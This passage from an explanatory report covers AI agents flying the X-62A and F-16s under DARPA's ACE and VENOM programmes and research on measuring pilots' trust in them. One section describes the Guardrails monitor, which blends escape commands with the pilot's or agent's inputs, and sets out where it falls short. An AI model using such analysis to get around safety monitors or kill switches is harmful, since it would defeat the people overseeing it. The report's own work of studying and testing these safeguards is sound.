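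DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft first, but it skipped that stage because the Air Force Test Pilot School in California had a suitable full-sized one. That aircraft, the X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. An upgrade allowed outside software to fly it. The aircraft's computers send the software readings such as height and speed, the software returns commands such as a rate of roll, and the computers work out how to move the control surfaces. A safety pilot can disconnect the software independently.

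In early December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A over several days, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over ACE, reported no major issues. The agents behaved somewhat differently than in simulation, which he said was to be expected.

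### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the agents flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. They started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, since it would be very fast for either aircraft in a dogfight.

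Two pilots in the X-62A monitored the flying and switched between agents to compare them. The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software and made 21 test flights. According to Defense News, that count covers all flights from December 2022 to September 2023, so only some were dogfights against a crewed aircraft.

The developers had not yet trained the 2020 agents to follow safety rules. For the real flights, the team wrote such rules into the software, sometimes revising it within a day. The X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The 2023 flights did not repeat the 2020 contest in real aircraft, because an agent that stayed 2,000 feet from its opponent could not use Falco's tactic of closing in until it almost hit the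 other plane.

### The unused switch and the missing score

Kohler reports that the test pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights, so no agent did anything on those flights that an experienced pilot thought bad enough to stop. This supports Hefron's claim that the Air Force could test such agents safely, which he described as the purpose of the flights.

The absence of disconnections is weak evidence of how often an agent would fail in regular use. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the result would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one disconnection in every seven or eight flights. The team also kept changing the software, so the flights did not test one fixed system. Other safeguards may have caught mistakes before anyone needed to disconnect the agent. A count of how often the safety software corrected an agent would be more informative.

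During a nose-to-nose pass, the main protection must have been the planned distance and the limits in the software, not the switch. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, less than the two seconds that even an alert pilot needs to begin a recovery. If an agent had suddenly turned towards the other aircraft at the closest point, the safety pilot might well have reacted too late.

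Officials also declined to say who won, citing "national security". Their refusal does not reveal the result, since they could have withheld wins to avoid showing an adversary how capable the agents were, or losses to avoid embarrassing the programme. Even a published tally would be hard to interpret, because the team varied the starting positions and the agents. Without one, outsiders cannot use the 2023 flights to argue that an agent fights better or worse than a human pilot. The best-known scores are still the 5–0 results, which come from a simulator.

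Hefron said that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called dogfighting "the problem to solve so we could start testing" autonomous AI in the air, and said every lesson applied to other tasks. They were right that a safety test can succeed whoever wins, but a pilot deciding whether to go into combat beside an agent will also want to know whether it can fight.

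### Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while an agent flew it. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. Kendall had told senators in April that a pilot would accompany him and just watch, and that he hoped neither of them would have to fly.

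Kendall relied on the agent at some risk to his own life. The flight adds little evidence about the agent, because it was a single flight, with a safety pilot on board, after more than a year of tests. Kendall also had a policy to promote, the Air Force's plan for a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with AI, the first of which were to operate by 2028. The X-62A's demonstrations of combat manoeuvres continued in the year of Kendall's flight, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

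### The limits around an agent

Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters in April 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Engineers can trace why a conventional autopilot moved the elevator, but they often cannot explain a neural network's output, and no test programme could cover every situation in a dogfight.

Engineers try to show that the aircraft will stay safe whatever the agent commands. They can put a simpler program between the agent and the controls to check the commands against limits on g, height or position. The safety case then depends mainly on this program, which they can analyse, and on the pilot's ability to disconnect the agent.

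Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program of this kind, called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. No AI agent was flying. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits instead. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. If the escape would stay well within the limits, the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes in the commands for the escape, which in outline works like this:

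command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

The value λ sets how control is shared, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where Guardrails does. Unlike Auto GCAS, Guardrails begins to intervene well before the last moment and takes over gradually.

In one test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed towards both without crossing either, and kept partial control throughout. In other tests, the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary on the map. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly along the boundary, and held it there while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. On one run, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that bank needs about 3.9 g, just inside the team's 4 g limit.

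Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the measured g slightly exceeded the limit on several runs. They had limited the g that Guardrails could command and assumed that the aircraft would settle at that value without overshooting. The excess was a fraction of a g, which made no difference to safety at 4 g, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified model of the aircraft.

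The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept trying to fly below the floor. The team could have reduced this by taking away more of the pilot's control, but chose not to. The guardrails did not yet keep the aircraft away from other aircraft, the limit that matters most in a dogfight. Singletary runs a company that develops such software, so an independent test would be useful.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a badly behaved agent, but not an exact one. An agent can change its commands many times a second and may give commands that no pilot would think of.

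### Standard F-16s and a live target

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much testing the Air Force can do. Under the VENOM programme, the Air Force and DARPA have converted a group of standard F-16s so that agents can fly them. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights* (2026) reports that the converted aircraft began flying in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that an agent controlled one during a flight in July. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first flight came two years after the modifications began.

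The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot uses one switch to choose between human and AI control. DVIDS describes a test pilot taxiing out alone. If solo flights become routine, one person will have to watch the agent, the instruments and the sky, a job that two pilots shared in the X-62A's dogfights.

In an Air Force press release, VENOM test pilot Tim Stevens called the first flights a "starting line" and said the team was excited to see what would follow. The Air Force would have been unlikely to quote a pilot there who disliked the project. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme at DARPA, was more guarded. He saw "tremendous potential" but said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat (DARPA, 2026). His doubts deserve more weight than the praise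 because he had an interest in presenting the work favourably.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, listed some gaps in the X-62A's work. The aircraft did not use real-world sensors, and it had not flown in contested environments, against uncooperative adversaries, or on missions other than air-to-air.

The Air Force has since begun to test agents with real sensors. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported in August that an agent had flown the X-62A on 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights in April 2026. The agent steered using live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. This partly answers the complaint about Falco's perfect information. But an intercept is generally simpler than a dogfight, and the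 T-38 was not an enemy trying to hide or shoot back. In a parallel programme, engineers installed another developer's agent and evaluated rules meant to keep it within limits its operators had set.

### Aircraft with no safety pilot

DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. The Air Force wants to apply the results to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly beside crewed fighters such as the F-35 and carry out strikes and reconnaissance.

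These uncrewed aircraft would have no pilot on board to disconnect the agent. A pilot in a nearby fighter might be able to intervene by data link, but an enemy could jam the link, and the pilot might be too busy fighting to notice the problem. Safety would therefore depend more on the limits in the software than it did in the F-16 trials. A failure would not kill anyone on board, but it could still cause a collision with the fighter beside it.

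Officials have avoided saying whether agents will eventually replace fighter pilots. Valpiani called the question "speculative, almost philosophical" and left it to the Air Force's planners. He expected agents to add to what pilots do without necessarily replacing them, and gave Auto GCAS as an example. Banger also expected the fighter pilot's job to change rather than disappear.

The comparison with Auto GCAS is only partly reassuring. Auto GCAS steps in just before a crash, while ACE, which also measured pilots' trust in the agents, set out to have software do the dogfighting itself. Valpiani himself described dogfighting as one of the most difficult skills a military pilot has to master. DARPA offers pilots command of several aircraft in exchange, which may well be more important work, but pilots who fear losing the part of the job that took longest to learn have understood the programme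 correctly.

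## Measuring whether pilots trust an AI agent

When DARPA launched ACE in 2019, it planned to measure, predict, calibrate and increase pilots' trust in combat software, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). The aims of calibrating and increasing trust can conflict, because calibrating a pilot's trust in a poor agent means reducing it.

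Officials have also used "trust" to describe an agent's behavior. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, said that in ACE it meant that an agent achieved its objectives in a dogfight while complying with established norms for safe and ethical flying, according to Defense One (2024). Engineers can check compliance from flight recordings without questioning pilots, but an agent could meet this standard while the pilots who flew with it remained wary.

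### Managing a battle while the agent flies

Researchers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory study pilots' trust in an AI agent using L-29s, two-seat jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. Air Force test pilots have made many flights in them, according to DARPA. The pilot works on tasks from the wider battle while the agent directs the dogfight. The researchers want to know whether pilots leave the agent alone or take over when they should, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

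The agent generates control inputs for the L-29, and a safety pilot in the cockpit carries them out, according to the online article *Automating Flight Control*. This arrangement exposes the pilot whose trust is being measured to real g-forces, which a ground simulator cannot do, without connecting experimental software to the controls. But if that pilot knows that a human is flying, some of his trust may be in the safety pilot, who would presumably refuse a dangerous command.

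Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what the pilot does. Sensors record where his head and eyes point. If he keeps looking up from his other work to check on the agent, he may distrust it, but he may instead be curious or have little else to do. A pilot who never looks up may trust the agent completely or be too busy to check.

Takeovers are easier to count. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA looked to a measure from self-driving cars, the number of miles driven between disengagements. But a pilot may disconnect an agent he generally trusts because it made a mistake, and even a suspicious pilot has little reason to intervene when the agent flies well. Test pilots never disconnected the agents during the X-62A's dogfights in 2023, but this is weak evidence of how much the pilots trusted them.

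Heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, also change with effort, fear and g-force. DARPA claims only that such signals give researchers "clues". Collecting them may also affect the trust being measured, since *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists whether pilots accept a system having access to their bodily data among the influences on trust.

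Researchers can also ask pilots to rate their trust in the agent. This is the most direct measure of an attitude, but it interrupts pilots if they are asked during the fight and depends on their memory if they are asked afterwards.

### When trust is too high or too low

To say whether a pilot trusts an agent too much, researchers also need to know how good the agent is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities. P(auto) is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task, P(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P(trust) is the pilot's estimate of P(auto). Then:

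overtrust: P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)

undertrust: P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

Suppose that, from a given position, the agent would win 70 per cent of fights and the pilot would win 60 per cent. If the pilot thinks the agent would win only half, he undertrusts it and will probably take over when he shouldn't. If he thinks it would win 95 per cent, his estimate is far too high, but the definition does not count this as overtrust because leaving the agent in control is still the better choice. The definition therefore counts only errors that are likely to lead the pilot to the wrong choice, whereas Lee and See's calibration is how closely trust matches ability.

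The formula also leaves out the pilot's estimate of his own ability. Suppose he correctly puts the agent's chance of success at 70 per cent but thinks his own is 80 per cent, when it is really 60. He will take over and probably do worse. He neither overtrusts nor undertrusts the agent by the formula, but he has misjudged his own ability, and a display that shows him more about the agent may not correct that.

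Taylor's company, SoarTech, led the first phase of ACE's work on trust and built a virtual-reality cockpit to try out such displays. One indicator showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found it useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. A second indicator estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This was hard to calculate, and Taylor concluded that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful. A third warned of the direction and force of the next turn, but it wasn't fully working when pilots tried it.

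Some agents reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow, so the engineers had to smooth the information before displaying it. Taylor also noted that a display could reduce trust in an agent that was performing well. Taylor added that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the agent.

### What ACE's researchers have published

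Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported that the first phase had measured and modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and their bodily responses, and that the next step was to compare that trust with what the agents could do. The article is largely SoarTech's own account and gives no figures.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, by Highland, Schnell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine pilots flew nine short combat scenarios, working as mission managers while monitoring the agent. The researchers call it the first real-time measurement of objective signs of trust in realistic live flight. They left the task of sorting the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to later work. The experiment therefore showed that researchers could collect such signs during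 a dogfight, but not whether the pilots were right to trust the agent as much as they did.

Another Iowa study, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), examined how factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions affected pilots' workload while an agent flew. Workload matters for interpreting the other measures, because a pilot who ignores his secondary task during a close pass may have no attention to spare, however much he trusts the agent.

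The most encouraging result comes from Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), which ACE partly funded. Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while agents were "simulated to be in control". The pilots performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload with a system that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other work than without it.

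Better performance with less effort is useful whatever the pilots thought of the agent. The increase in trust is harder to interpret because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. A display that made them trust a bad agent more would be dangerous.

In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held what DARPA called a Trust Capstone, using simulators to find out how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA said flights in the X-62A to calibrate trust would follow later that year. No results from either appear to have been published, so after seven years, ACE's public evidence on pilots' trust comes mainly from small studies in training jets.

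### A threshold that changes during the flight

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how trust changes over a flight. The aircraft was a Quad City Challenger 2, a two-seat light aeroplane that the Canadian company Ribbit had equipped to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disconnect the system, or a crew on the ground could supervise it. The researchers reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023.

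They describe trust as a level between 0 and 1, and compare it with a threshold that depends on the situation. The pilot takes over when:

trust < threshold

Suppose a pilot's trust in the system stays at 0.7 throughout a flight. If he requires 0.2 for taxiing and 0.8 for landing, he will let the system taxi the aircraft but will land it himself. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust by counting takeovers unless they also know how much trust the pilot thought each task required.

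Crews saw little risk in taxiing, but pilots still sometimes took over when an engineer looking at the data would have seen the software working as intended. They grew impatient because it accelerated and braked more gently than they did.

During take-off the threshold rose with the aircraft's speed, and the pilot kept his hand over the disconnect switch. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot felt stress and distrust even when the movement was safe. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell again.

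Trust grew slowly during cruise, where the system gave a smoother ride than the test pilot and held its path more precisely. Wang and colleagues think experience with ordinary autopilots helped trust grow, although it may also have led the crews to expect more of the system. The threshold for trust was highest during landing, when the aircraft had to lose speed and height precisely.

One exception is hard to explain by performance. Engineers needed to rock the aircraft back and forth at increasing frequencies to measure how it responded. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. The researchers suggest that being thrown about feels worse to someone who is not in control.

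These observations are more convincing than the trust curves that accompany them. Only two pilots and three engineers took part, and they rated their trust afterwards while reviewing cockpit videos and flight data. They based those ratings partly on their body language and on when they had disconnected the autopilot, so it is unsurprising that low trust coincided with takeovers. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the tests for other purposes and that their models cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions.

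### One unreliable drone among four

Pilots commanding several drones have to decide how much one drone's mistake should affect their trust in the others. In earlier laboratory work, people who saw one unreliable aid came to trust reliable ones less, which researchers call the pull-down or contagion effect. Joseph Lyons, who also studied trust in Auto GCAS, worked with four colleagues to test this on fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan (2024) reports their findings in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, and Mator and Piper describe the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

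Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a fighter simulator with four drones. In two scenarios all the drones worked properly. In the other four, one drone lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller told him. At the end of each scenario he chose one drone to attack an important ground target, and he rated his trust in the drones and the mental effort they had required.

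The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. Pilots who trusted a drone more tended to report less effort. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, expecting this might help pilots judge each one separately, but it made no significant difference.

Lyons stressed that this was one study with a small sample. A simple paired comparison of 13 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.85 of a standard deviation. Repeating scenarios improves that chance somewhat, but the study could still have missed a modest spread of distrust. The fault was also mild, and a drone that attacked the wrong target might well affect pilots' opinion of the whole group.

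Mator and Piper say a pilot should ideally judge each drone by its own reliability. That is right if a drone makes a mistake because its own sensor is broken. But if all four drones run the same agent and the agent caused the mistake, the other three could make it too, so the pilot should trust them less. F-16 pilots made a similar distinction when they blamed faulty parts rather than Auto GCAS itself. During a fight, a pilot may be unable to tell which kind of fault he has just seen.

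### Ratings, heartbeats and decisions

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, compared what people said about a system with what they did. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience commanded four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet combined the drones' sensor data and gave a confidence score for whether each of five signals came from a real target or a decoy. The researchers made the scores accurate in some cases and misleading in others. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

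Average trust was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones. Participants also followed bad recommendations less often than good ones. Since they received reports on whether each decision had been correct, these results are good evidence that people adjust their trust when they can see how a system performs.

Scielzo and Lin add that early recommendations mattered most, and that trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. This finding is less certain because the mission that started well also had more good recommendations overall, three out of five compared with two. The paper's design table also lists that mission as inaccurate throughout, which contradicts the description in the results.

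The live ratings did not correlate significantly with how often participants followed the recommendations on a tablet or how accurately they identified targets. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission did, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.41, but by then participants knew how the mission had gone. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using trust ratings to predict whether a pilot will take over the controls.

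The physiological data were worse. The simulator's metal shell blocked the wristbands' wireless signals, and experimenters' errors lost more data, leaving only heart readings from the pilots. These changed around the time pilots learned whether they had been right. The change was statistically significant but only about 7 per cent of a standard deviation. Even a larger change might have indicated relief or annoyance rather than trust.

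The pilots scored 3.96 on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology, compared with 3.58 for the novices. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so the result doesn't support the idea that older pilots are naturally more suspicious of automation. But with 14 people in each group, the study can't separate the effects of age and profession.

### Pilots who help to build the agent

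Test pilots are the obvious choice to fly with an experimental agent, though, as in the Auto GCAS studies, their trained scepticism may lower their trust in it and their work on the software may raise it. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

In Have Remy, a project to teach an agent to evade missiles, the Test Pilot School students who evaluated the agent also chose the scenario and helped shape its training, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). One of them, First Lieutenant James Wang, sat in the front seat while the agent flew, and told Aerospace America that the flight was "memorable" and "extremely nauseating".

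Involving pilots so early probably improves the agent, as it did Auto GCAS. But a student who has helped train an agent knows more about it than a squadron pilot will, so his trust is better evidence about the design than about how other pilots will receive it.

The software also changes quickly. Lockheed's engineers used the students' feedback to correct the code and loaded the new version into the X-62A within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Malcolm Cotting, the school's director of research, told Defence Connect that flight data improved the algorithms "at a remarkably fast pace".

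Rapid revision helps developers but makes it harder to learn what an agent will do. An F-16 pilot knows that Auto GCAS will roll the wings level and pull up, whichever version of the software he has. A retrained neural network may win more fights on average but behave differently in a situation the pilot thought he understood. If researchers average his trust over several versions, the result may not reflect his trust in any one of them.

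### Learning by flying with it

Many military pilots think the way to build trust in AI-piloted aircraft is to fly with them as much as possible. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter tactics instructor, argued for this in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, saying that naval aviators must be able to trust drones as much as they trust human wingmen. This is his opinion, and no published study seems to have followed fighter pilots through repeated flights with successive versions of an AI agent.

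Still, repeated exposure has better support than any alternative. The crews in Wang and colleagues' study came to trust their aircraft more as they watched it hold its path, and Scielzo and Lin's participants lowered their ratings when the advice was bad. The Auto GCAS test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues studied had also grown more trusting with experience. Displays may speed up this learning, but pilots need a way to check whether the display is reliable.

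Pilots who fly with an agent learn only how it behaves on those flights. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100 fights. A pilot who flies 20 fights with it has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake. If engineers replace the software after five fights, he has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none from that version. He may then trust the agent more than it deserves, even though he saw its real performance.

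Simulators can fill part of that gap by showing pilots the situations in which an agent loses or breaks a limit. Engineers would also have to keep one version in service long enough for pilots to learn how it behaves, and repeat some of the training whenever an update changed that behavior. Airlines already train pilots in the differences between versions of an airliner, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a manufacturer leaving a new function out of that training.
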